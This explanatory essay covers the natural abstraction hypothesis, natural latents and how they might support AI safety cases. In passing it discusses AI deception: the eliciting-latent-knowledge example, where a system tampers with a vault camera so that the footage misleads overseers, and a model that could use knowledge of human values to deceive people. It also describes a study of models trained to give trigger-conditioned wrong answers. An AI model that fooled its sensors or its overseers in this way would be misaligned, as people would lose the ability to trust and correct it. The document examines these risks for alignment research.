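# Natural abstractions as a basis for guarantees that AI concepts match human concepts

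## Concepts as latent variables, and the natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, learn approximately the same high-level concepts because the physical world favours those concepts over others. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has developed it since about 2020. The hypothesis matters to alignment because people describe what they want in terms of concepts such as trees, cars and other people, and those descriptions can guide an AI system only if it has internal counterparts to those concepts. A system's good predictions do not show that it has them.

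In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" and "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fit equally well, because wherever one of these is present, so are the others. Quine argued that further questions would not settle the translation, since the linguist can adjust the translation of the questions to compensate. Rival translation manuals could then fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible. Philosophers dispute whether this indeterminacy of translation affects human languages. The corresponding claim about models is weaker, and arithmetic is enough to prove it.

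Suppose two strangers walk down different streets every morning. It rains on half of all days, and each stranger carries an umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. One model of the umbrellas includes these facts. In a second model, the first stranger decides by flipping a coin, and the second does whatever the first does with probability 82%. Both models give a 41% chance of two umbrellas, 41% of none, and 9% for each mixed case, so no amount of data on the two umbrellas can distinguish them, even though only the first model includes rain. Data on more strangers would rule out the coin-flip model, but a model that merely stores the frequency of every combination of umbrellas will always match the rain model's predictions.

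Wentworth gave a more extreme version in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. A system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, so that everything in between looks like noise, and still behave optimally. He concluded that if minds do share concepts, optimal behaviour alone cannot be the cause. He expects the cause to be how training and evolution select systems, perhaps because they favour strategies that still work when the data change a little.

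### The vocabulary

Rain in the first model is a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity used to explain observations but not directly observed itself. The umbrellas are the observables, the variables whose values two agents both see and predict. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts, here latents, that it uses to model the world. Two agents can share observables but have different ontologies. For example, a cook and a chemist watching the same pan may both predict that the sauce is about to split, but the cook thinks in terms of heat and richness, and the chemist in terms of droplets and emulsifiers.

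The umbrellas are correlated, because seeing the first raises the chance of the second from 50% to 82%. But for someone who knows that it is raining, the chance of the second umbrella is 90% whether or not the first stranger has one. The umbrellas are independent given the rain: P(A, B | L) = P(A | L) × P(B | L), where A and B are the umbrellas and L is the rain.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x. If it rains on half of all days, the entropy of whether it will rain on a given day is 1 bit. If it rains on only one day in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because "no" is usually the right answer.

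Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a probability distribution Q is from another distribution P: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. If a traveller arrives in the dry town still expecting a 50% chance of rain each day, the divergence of that forecast from the town's actual weather is about 0.53 bits a day.

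Mutual information, the number of bits one variable carries about another, is the divergence between the two variables' true joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For the two umbrellas it is 0.32 bits, and it drops to zero given the weather. So we can measure, in bits, how far a real system is from satisfying a statement such as "these observables are independent given this latent".

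### Wentworth's three claims

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided the hypothesis into three parts.

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

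"Far away" can mean distant in space, in time, or in the number of causal steps. A gear consists of an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. An electrical engineer can model a resistor with V = IR (voltage equals current times resistance), because knowing how its molecules move wouldn't improve predictions about a distant part of the circuit. In a box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls, chaos amplifies even a tiny uncertainty about where the balls started until their exact positions are unpredictable. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain predictable, and these are the quantities in the ideal gas law.

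Wentworth also asks the reader to imagine early scientists studying a sled on a slope. Billions of things could conceivably affect its speed, including the phase of the moon and any curses on the hill, but controlling perhaps a dozen of them makes the speed repeatable. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth remarks that something like this has to hold fairly often for science to work the way it does. This is good evidence for abstractability but weaker evidence for convergence, since a short summary could exist without every mind settling on the same one.

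Wentworth classed the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical. He wanted theorems for the third, and experiments to find out which theorems to look for. He planned to simulate realistic systems in fine detail, compute which information survives at a distance, and see whether people would recognise the result. He would then train networks in environments whose abstractions he already knew and look for those abstractions inside the networks. He eventually wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and reports them in a standard format.

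### Universality and redundant information

The three-part statement runs together two questions: whether minds share concepts, and which mathematics describes the concepts they share. Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), separated them. They treat abstractability as background and regard some version of it as uncontentious. The claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions they call the universality hypothesis, which has four subclaims:

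- 1a. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of one relatively small body of information, and none of them track the rest.
- 1b. The abstractions that they actually use form a roughly discrete set.
- 1c. Most general-purpose systems can learn all the abstractions in that set.
- 1d. Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems that use them.

Their example for the first two is a rotating gear. Under subclaim 1a, different minds may track its speed of rotation, its mass or its temperature, but no mind tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. Suppose one mind keeps only the sum of the speed and the temperature, in some fixed units, while another keeps only the speed plus twice the temperature. Both draw on the same small body of information, so 1a holds, but neither can work out the other's number from its own. The weights can vary smoothly, so there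 is a continuous family of such mixtures, and 1a doesn't imply that minds will use speed and temperature themselves as concepts. Subclaim 1b is the further assertion that minds do use speed and temperature rather than mixtures of them.

Claim 1b matters a good deal because a translator can match one concept with another only if concepts are separate. Jenner and colleagues add that perfect discreteness is not to be expected, since slightly different abstractions may suit systems with different values or surroundings. The claim is that this ambiguity is too small for neighbouring concepts to blend. They also pointed out that none of the mathematics up to 2023 addressed 1b, because it defined all the shared information at once without dividing it into separate concepts. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, whom they cite, has speculated that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions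 for them to be of much use.

Subclaim 1c allows for differences in experience. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of snow, but forms one after very few examples. If the same holds for AI systems, their concepts will not be fundamentally alien to us, though a much larger mind might track things in more detail than a human brain can hold.

Wentworth makes a related argument about infants in the AXRP interview. A child learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all images of about a million bits into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. So the child must start with strong expectations about which categories are likely to have names. That seems right, but parent and child have the same kind of brain, and the expectations could come from the brain as easily as from the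 world. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues count similarities among human minds as only weak evidence that all minds converge.

The class of "most cognitive systems" also remains vague. They report that Wentworth's working answer is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". This includes animals and trained neural networks, but it is unclear how much else it includes.

The redundant information hypothesis, as Jenner and colleagues call it, is an answer to the second question. According to this hypothesis, natural abstractions are functions of information that many separate parts of a system each contain (their subclaim 2a). For example, any small patch of the gear is enough to estimate its rotation well, using the average speed of the atoms in the patch and their distance from the axle, whereas the velocity of a single atom appears nowhere else. Formal definitions of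 this redundancy exist (2b), though Wentworth was less confident about them than about most of the other subclaims. The hypothesis is substantive because most information in our universe is not redundant (2c). The proposed reason is that physical influence passes only between neighbours, and noise and chaos destroy most of the information along the way (2d).

This still does not show that concepts are discrete, since a mixture of speed and temperature is as redundant as speed and temperature themselves. Neither hypothesis implies the other. Minds might share concepts that this mathematics describes badly, or the mathematics might describe real structure that some capable minds ignore.

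Philosophers have long debated natural kinds, categories that follow real divisions in nature rather than human convention. Universality resembles the position that such kinds exist and that many of our categories track them. However, Jenner and colleagues expect "car" to be a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", whereas philosophers disagree about whether man-made things can be natural kinds.

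### From the telephone theorem to natural latents

Early in his programme, Wentworth worked on a question close to Quine's problem. In *A Correspondence Theorem* he asked when the parts of one model must have counterparts in any other model that predicts the same data well enough. His theorem covered the case where the first model makes deterministic predictions about how some observables relate. He set it aside as a dead end, then returned to it in 2021, when he found deterministic relations in his work on information at a distance.

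Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is named after the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later ones, where each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never rises as n grows and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has, each step passes on all the remaining information about M₀. The theorem states that in this limit the remaining information is contained in a quantity that successive messages share exactly. Formally, there are functions fₙ such that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability approaching 1. In the game, this quantity might be the length of the message, which players often get right even after they have garbled the words. In a box of gas, where the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive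 times, it is the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

The equality need only hold in the limit, so the theorem applies more widely than it first appears to. Suppose someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an old one, with a small error each time, then throws the old one away and repeats the process with every new string. No single string preserves the original length. But the average length of each generation converges as the strings multiply, and it remains a noisy measurement of the first string's length indefinitely.

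It is unclear how much the Telephone Theorem tells us about concepts. Leon Lang commented on the post that the theorem amounts to two modest facts, a summary he himself called uncharitable. The first is that to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to keep the probabilities that Mₙ implies for M₀. The second is that those probabilities eventually stop changing. Neither fact explains how to find temperature or pressure in a new system. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* shows that, for finite variables, two successive messages carry the same information about M₀ exactly when every pair of values that can occur together implies the same probabilities for M₀. Jenner and colleagues fully proved the theorem and found that it is much narrower than Wentworth's commentary on it. They also doubted that everyday concepts should be defined by an infinite limit. For example, the speed of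 a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but information about it is lost in noise by the time it reaches another galaxy.

Another problem was that the surviving information depends on the direction in which one looks. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan described a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside, so that observers on different sides would arrive at different summaries. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) removed the dependence on direction with a procedure called resampling, which discards the value of one variable, draws a new value from its probabilities given all the others, and repeats this many times with different variables. Any information that survives must have been stored in more than one place. If a sheet of paper records a coin flip without error, the coin and the paper can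 each be restored from the other, and the result lasts forever. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each round has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it remains.

Wentworth argued that the information which survives resampling includes everything that can travel far in any direction, and wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven". In the same passage he conceded that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Jenner and colleagues replied that abstractability is the claim that this dimension is low, and Wentworth has since agreed that his wording was too strong. He also told the three reviewers that the post's first theorem, which says that interactions stay local once the surviving information is known, had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. His argument for the main result relies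 on that theorem.

Wentworth also made a more ambitious claim, which he later withdrew. In *Maxent and Abstractions Current Best Arguments* (2022), he proposed that distributions involving abstract summaries take a maximum-entropy form, meaning that they are as spread out as they can be while matching a short list of averages. The bell curve is the best-known example. If the claim had been right, a computer could have stored and calculated abstractions compactly, as the planned experiments required. Wentworth described one of his arguments as hand-wavy, but by the end of the year, in *The Plan 2022 Update*, he reported having a proof. That proof relied on the faulty locality theorem. By March 2023 he had told Jenner and colleagues that the proof was wrong, that he had no other evidence for the claim as stated, and that he put the chance of the whole statement being false at 80%. A related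 theorem about when such distributions arise passed Jenner and colleagues' formal check, but its connection to abstractions is now unclear.

In a discussion of the same update, Wentworth also wrote that he and a colleague had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, and that it "basically did not work". Almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, Jenner and colleagues found no major empirical test of the hypothesis.

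In December 2022 Wentworth proposed defining an abstraction as a minimal latent, the smallest variable that makes all the observables independent of one another. This definition drops the notion of distance and the resampling procedure used in earlier versions of the theory. It led to the natural latent, which also makes the observables independent, but which an agent can work out from any one of them alone. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists the field's outputs, including a paper on natural latents by Wentworth and David Lorell, a rival theory of concepts called condensation, and the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that more capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. It estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on natural abstractions full-time.

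## The safety argument and what it would and would not show

A theory of shared concepts can contribute to AI safety only as part of an argument that a particular system is safe, which engineers call a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

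*Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a safety case as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular training or deployment setting. It also cites a British defence standard that requires a body of evidence and limits the claim to "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a model that answers gardening questions would therefore be little evidence that the same model could safely run a chemical plant.

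AISI expects the evidence to include experiments, mathematical and conceptual arguments for why a method works, and failed attempts by capable testers to break the safety measures. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then, so it planned to publish sketches instead.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), a member of AISI's alignment team, used debate to show how a safety case might combine theory and experiment. Debate is a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. A safety case built on it needs a theorem that the debaters are honest at equilibrium, the point where none of them can do better by changing strategy. It also needs evidence that training has reached an equilibrium. Pfau contrasted this approach with testing alone, which can't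 cover every case in advance, and with a proof that a model behaves safely on every input, which he thought would be hard to get. An argument from natural abstractions would similarly combine a theorem about what follows from certain conditions with measurements of whether a particular network meets them.

### Five premises

Suppose a company wants a trained model to drive forklifts in a warehouse where people also work. The company plans to read from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes an input) whether there is a person in the aisle ahead, and to cut the forklift's power if there is. It needs a reason to believe that what it reads matches what people mean by "person". The natural abstractions programme suggests a reason, which can be reconstructed as an argument with five premises, though nobody in the programme appears to have published it in this form.

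1. People and the model make the same predictions about the relevant observables.
2. The human concept is a natural latent over those observables, or meets the conditions of some other theorem that makes it unique.
3. The model's internal variables fully explain how the observables depend on one another.
4. The translation from those variables to the human concept is simple enough to find, and remains correct on the inputs that the model meets in use.
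5. The safety measure and the model's behaviour both depend on the concept that the translation finds.

If the first three are true, a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell implies that the human concept is a function of the model's internal variables. The other two are needed to get from the existence of that function to a safe truck.

The company would have to test premise 1 by measurement. It could ask people and the model how likely a microphone is to pick up footsteps given a certain camera picture, and express the disagreement in bits. It would also need a theorem about how much disagreement there can be before the rest of the argument fails. But developers usually want models that predict better than people do, and wherever a model does, its predictions differ from people's and the premise is false. The argument therefore works best for the parts of the world that people already understand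 well.

Premise 2 needs a proof that only one latent can meet the conditions, and data showing that the human concept meets them. Suppose the observables are the camera picture, the sound of footsteps, and the signal from each worker's badge. Mediation requires that once we know whether someone is in the aisle, the footsteps give no further information about the badge signal. Redundancy requires that any one of the three observables is enough to tell whether someone is there. A worker who stands still breaks redundancy, because the microphone picks up no footsteps even though someone is in the aisle. The company could choose different observables, but then it would have to check the conditions again. It would also need to know when people would say a person is in the aisle, including in odd cases such as a mannequin or a worker hidden inside a crate.

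The company would also test premise 3 on a given network by measuring how much mutual information remains between the observables once it knows the network's internal variables. To expect the same result from networks that nobody has measured, it would need a selection theorem, which is a proof that systems shaped by a given training or selection pressure will have a given internal structure.

Premise 3 is trivially true if the internal variables include an exact copy of every sensor reading. Someone who knows all the readings can't learn anything more about one of them from another, so the condition holds. The concept "person" is then a function of the internal variables only because it is a function of the readings. The company already knew that cameras and microphones can be used to detect people, so it has learned nothing new, and it still has to build the detector.

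That is why premise 4 matters. A function can exist without anyone being able to find it or write it down, as in Wentworth's example of a system that encrypts everything between its inputs and its outputs. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers an extreme case where the translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system. He thinks the more realistic danger is a translation that fits but is so long that developers would need great precision to instil it. *The pointer resolution problem* raises a different worry, that a model may well have a concept for the thing people care about, but a very fuzzy one. For example, a self-driving truck that has only had to avoid collisions might not distinguish sharply between a person and a trolley.

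A theorem might bound the length of the translation under some assumptions about the network. Without such a theorem, the company has to search for a translation and test it. Tests on fresh data from the same warehouse would catch a translation that had only memorised its examples, but they would not show whether it still works when smoke fills the aisle. For that, the company would need either tests in smoke or a proof that smoke makes no difference.

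Engineers can make half of premise 5 true by wiring the readout to the power switch. To test the other half, that the model's own behaviour depends on the concept, researchers have to change the concept inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes. An emergency shutdown needs only an accurate readout. But if the company wants to infer the model's plans from the concept, or change those plans by editing the concept, the model has to use that concept when it plans.

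Further training can change the network's internals, so the measurements behind the last three premises would go out of date. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of existing AI safety cases. In their view, these mostly try to justify a system at the moment of release, on the grounds that tests have found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engineering, where confidence comes from decisions made throughout development as well as from test flights that don't end in crashes.

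No published safety case appears to rest on shared concepts. Feakins and colleagues discuss work that includes an inability argument and a sketch based on control. In the first, a model is safe because it lacks the skill to mount a serious cyberattack. In the second, the developer's precautions would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm. Neither requires a model to think in human terms. AISI's 2024 plans came a little closer. They included a collaboration on evaluations that use interpretability (the study of how a network works internally) and an outline of how interpretability tools might detect a misaligned model or help to correct it.

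### Reading what a model believes

If the premises held for enough concepts, people could find out what a model represents as true about a situation they can't observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this would be valuable and why ordinary training may not make it possible.

They imagine an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault with a diamond inside. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. But to predict that video correctly, the system must have taken into account what happened, so the information people need is somewhere inside it.

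An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People can supply the right answers in simple cases, and the developers hope that the reporter will go on answering honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator works out the human concept from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond.
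- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and seeing the list of actions.

In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. When the system fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people sometimes make mistakes in the training answers, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

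Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so it was enough that the training data did not rule the simulator out. They did not show that training would produce it.

The vault is a difficult case for the first two premises, even though natural latents characterise the human concept by its relation to the observables and not by people's answers to hard questions. Suppose the observables are successive frames of the video. In ordinary footage, each frame reveals both what the picture shows and whether the diamond is there, because the two always agree. Once the system tampers with the camera, the frames reveal only what the picture shows. A theorem about latents over the frames would then guarantee a translation for "the picture shows a diamond", which is no better than the simulator's answer.

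To recover "the diamond is there", we would need observables that the tampering doesn't affect, such as the weight resting on the pedestal. Premise 1 would then require people and the predictor to predict the same weight. A person who trusts the video predicts the weight of a diamond, while the predictor predicts an empty pedestal. So the premise fails in the situation where people most need the translation. A defender could reply that the concept carries over from ordinary situations, where people and the predictor agree, but that is an extra assumption about how the predictor represents unusual ones.

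Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's internals can be more accurate than its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. The probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers. This is encouraging, but the researchers had put the errors there themselves and could check the probes against known answers, which nobody has in the vault.

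Even limited success could be useful. In a talk announced by Adrian Gerlach, Christiano argued that eliciting a model's knowledge only in the most clear-cut cases would bring us much closer to deploying powerful systems safely. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* describes a still more modest idea, a detector that checks for signs that a language model is playing a villain. A detection is acceptable if the user asked for a superhero comic, but if the user asked for help with a disarmament conference, the software discards the text and starts again. The detector can raise some false alarms but must miss very few real cases. This approach requires reliably translating only one concept, without changing the model's goals.

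### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's more ambitious proposal is to state a goal in the model's own concepts and make the model pursue it. He calls this "retargeting the search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It assumes that natural abstractions exist and that the system contains a general-purpose search process, a component that takes in a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Developers would find the internal concept that matches the goal they want, find the search process, and rewire the process to aim at that concept.

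Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue it. Retargeting would solve inner alignment, because the developers would set the system's goal directly. It would not help with outer alignment, as Wentworth acknowledges. He wouldn't want to try it on a superintelligence, because he thinks a slightly wrong goal there would lead to human extinction.

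He also expects the first step to be more like writing a definition in the system's internal language than picking a concept from a list. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to define this way than "human values". Developers would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, so that the system never had time to become both capable and misaligned.

Commenters on the post disagreed at length about whether future systems will have a search process that anyone can retarget. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted it. He argued that no system can examine 10^100 plans, so it has to use rules of thumb to suggest a few promising ones. If most of the system's intelligence lies in those rules, replacing the goal that chooses between the suggestions may change little. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches through possible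 moves but depends on specialised knowledge about how to win. If someone changed its goal to maximising its number of pawns, much of that knowledge would be useless.

Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination is a helpful guide wherever the destination is, and a program can derive it by ignoring the walls. He also pointed to people, such as a man whose job over two years had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, and setting the moderation rules for a website. Someone had given the man each of these goals, and he had worked out how to achieve it.

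Shah came to accept that a trained system could have the structure Wentworth described, with one outermost goal and a search process that sets smaller problems for itself. He still expected real systems to be more closely adapted to their training than that. I think the human example shows that flexible planning is possible, but not that a planner has a separate slot for its goal which an engineer could find and overwrite. -->

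### If natural abstraction fails

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth explains what he thinks is at stake by comparing his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers and among the most pessimistic. Yudkowsky has written that an AI's thoughts are not made of the same concepts as ours. Wentworth reads this as a rejection of natural abstraction and works out what he would expect if Yudkowsky were right.

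Suppose people build systems far more powerful than themselves, and human concepts have no faithful translation into those systems' ontologies. Developers can't give such a system human values. They can't count on it to follow instructions either, because nothing inside it corresponds accurately to what the words mean. If it cares about keeping humans around, it cares about its own version of "humans", and may replace us with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Interpretability tools find only rough correlations, which break down in new situations. Developers could still hope for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, if that concept is natural enough that even a very alien mind has it.

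Wentworth writes that in that world, a 99% probability of doom would seem reasonable to him. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction at about 10–20%. Both numbers are personal judgements, and the first also depends on people building such powerful systems and letting them pursue their own goals. If natural abstraction does hold, Wentworth concludes only that the technical approaches are possible again, and each would still have to work.

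Yudkowsky's reply was less absolute than the view Wentworth attributed to him. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and he expected the large differences to be in concepts that depend on the mind using them.

### Representing a concept without pursuing it

A model could represent human values accurately because this helps it predict people, yet give those values no weight in its own decisions, just as two chess players can share every concept of the game and want opposite results. It could even use its knowledge of our values to deceive us, since deceiving people well requires knowing what they care about. One commenter on Wentworth's comparison with Yudkowsky expects advanced systems to represent human values fairly explicitly, but sees no reason why a system's own values should resemble them by default.

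Even if a short, adequate translation exists, Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably point a system in any direction its builders choose. He suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about this than about whether concepts are shared. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect training to point systems reliably either, and that his hopes mostly don't depend on it. When another commenter asked what they do depend on, he said there was no single thing, because nobody knows what the next kind of AI will look like, and gave retargeting the search as an example.

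This narrows the disagreement but makes the safety argument depend heavily on retargeting or some successor to it. If training can't connect the concept to the system's goals, developers have to make the connection by hand, which requires understanding how the system makes decisions as well as what it represents. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes a way to avoid part of this work. Developers would extract the system's world-model, the part that represents how things are, and discard the rest. They would then train a new decision-making component on top of the world-model, or write a search algorithm themselves, with a goal stated in the extracted concepts from the start.

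The proposal requires a world-model that developers can separate from the rest of the network, but the same essay describes evidence that the language models of its time didn't have one. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. Similarly, changes to what a model stored about cheese didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. A unified representation may exist that the edits missed, or one may appear only in more capable systems. Either way, finding a concept in one place doesn't show that all of the model's behaviour depends on that representation.

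Intentions may be harder to find in a network than concepts of things outside it. To locate "dog", researchers can show the network pictures of dogs and see which activations change. They have no comparable set of examples for "I intend to deceive the user", and a network's activations may look much the same when it is processing text about someone else's deception as when it is planning its own.

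In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth defends his focus on abstraction by calling it a "robust bottleneck", a problem that comes up in many approaches to alignment. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, objects that the programme misses the main bottleneck. Both claims could be true, because a problem can come up in every approach without being the hardest one in any of them. But the objection counts against treating a proof of shared concepts as most of a safety case, since the first four premises could all be true of a system whose concept of "person" exactly matches ours but which has no goal of keeping people safe.

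## The translation theorem for natural latents

The first three premises of the safety argument lead to a translation because of a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell found that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out the value of hers. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so the guarantee has to cover every latent he might have.

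### Two agents and three conditions

Alice and Bob each have a generative model, which assigns probabilities to what they observe and to the latents they use to explain it. They share two observables, X₁ and X₂. In the warehouse, X₁ could be the camera picture and X₂ the signal from the workers' badges. Alice has a latent L and Bob has a latent K, and either can be a single quantity or a long list of them. The theorem involves three conditions:

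- Agreement on observables: P(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂) is the same in Alice's model as in Bob's, for all values x₁ and x₂.
- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L) in Alice's model, and the same equation holds for K in Bob's model.
- Redundancy: L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, for some functions f₁ and f₂. In terms of entropy, H(L | X₁) = H(L | X₂) = 0 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on the observables. They also assume that each agent's latent mediates, since people who build a generative model normally want it to explain everything that connects the observables. Only Alice's latent has to satisfy the redundancy condition. The agents can disagree about the rest of the world, but they have to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. A different division may give a different natural latent.

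K mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given K according to Bob's probabilities, so Alice doesn't have to show that K corresponds to a real cause.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central result is that if K mediates between X₁ and X₂, and L is redundant over them, then L is a function of K. The earlier *Natural Latents: The Math* compares K to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Anything we can learn from either end alone must have passed through the pipe, so we can also learn it from K.

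For variables with finitely many values, the proof takes a few lines. Alice's L is a function of X₁, so it also has a value in Bob's model, where he can compute it as f₁(X₁). Because the agents make the same predictions, Bob agrees that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Now take any value k that K can have. L has the value l exactly when both functions do, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given k, so

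P(L = l | k) = P(f₁(X₁) = l | k) × P(f₂(X₂) = l | k) = P(L = l | k)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Since the probabilities of the possible values of L add up to 1, one value has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. Knowing k therefore determines the value of L.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the same result with diagrams, which make it easier to track the errors when mediation and redundancy hold only approximately.

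The proof also shows how to translate. Given k, Bob picks any value of X₁ that he considers possible and applies Alice's function f₁ to it. All the possible values give the same answer, so his choice doesn't matter.

Three corollaries follow for a natural latent, which is both a mediator and redundant:

- It is minimal among mediators. Every other mediator determines it, so every other mediator contains at least as much information.
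- It is maximal among redundant latents. It determines every other redundant latent, so none of them contains anything that it lacks.
- It is unique up to relabelling. If two latents over the same observables are both natural, each determines the other, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

For example, let S, A and B be three independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1. Let X₁ be the pair (S, A) and X₂ the pair (S, B). S is a natural latent because it is redundant and it mediates. It is redundant because we can read it off either pair. It mediates because once we know S, the only uncertainty left is A in X₁ and B in X₂, and A and B are independent.

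Every mediator fixes S. If some value of a mediator left S equally likely to be 0 or 1, there would be a 25% chance that the first bit of X₁ was 0 and the first bit of X₂ was 1, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value. But both bits are S, so they can't differ. The same contradiction arises if S is 1 with any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, because the chance of this mismatch would be p(1 − p).

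| Candidate latent | Entropy | Mediates? | Redundant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 0 bits | No | Yes |
| A | 1 bit | No | No |
| S | 1 bit | Yes | Yes |
| S and A (the same as X₁) | 2 bits | Yes | No |
| S, A and B | 3 bits | Yes | No |

The argument needs only two observables, even when there are more. In the warehouse, redundancy fails for the microphone because it can't detect a worker who stands still. But if the camera picture and the badge signal each determine whether someone is there, any latent that makes those two independent also determines whether someone is there.

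### Why only natural latents come with a guarantee

The full theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that both of their latents mediate. Alice can then guarantee that her latent L is a function of Bob's latent K, for every K that Bob might use, if and only if L is natural.

We have already proved the "if" part. For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. This is a mediator, because once we know X₁, X₂ can't tell us anything more about it. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, L must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so L must be a function of X₂ too. L is therefore redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural.

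A Bob who uses the coin-flip model of the umbrellas is one such example. The model's only latent is the first stranger's umbrella, which is one of the observables. Rain mediates between the umbrellas but isn't redundant over them, because you can't tell for certain from one umbrella whether it is raining. Alice therefore has no guarantee that Bob can recover her concept of rain, and with the coin-flip model he can't.

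The guarantee has to cover every possible Bob, because translation can succeed with a particular one by luck. If Alice and Bob both use the pair (S, A), their latents translate perfectly even though hers isn't natural. A Bob who used (S, B) instead could not recover A.

Alice's latent must also mediate, or the "only if" part would be false. Without that condition, Alice could always guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers by choosing a constant, which is a function of everything but carries no information about X₁ and X₂. Redundancy alone is enough for translation. Mediation ensures that Alice's latent also captures everything the observables have in common.

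### When a natural latent exists

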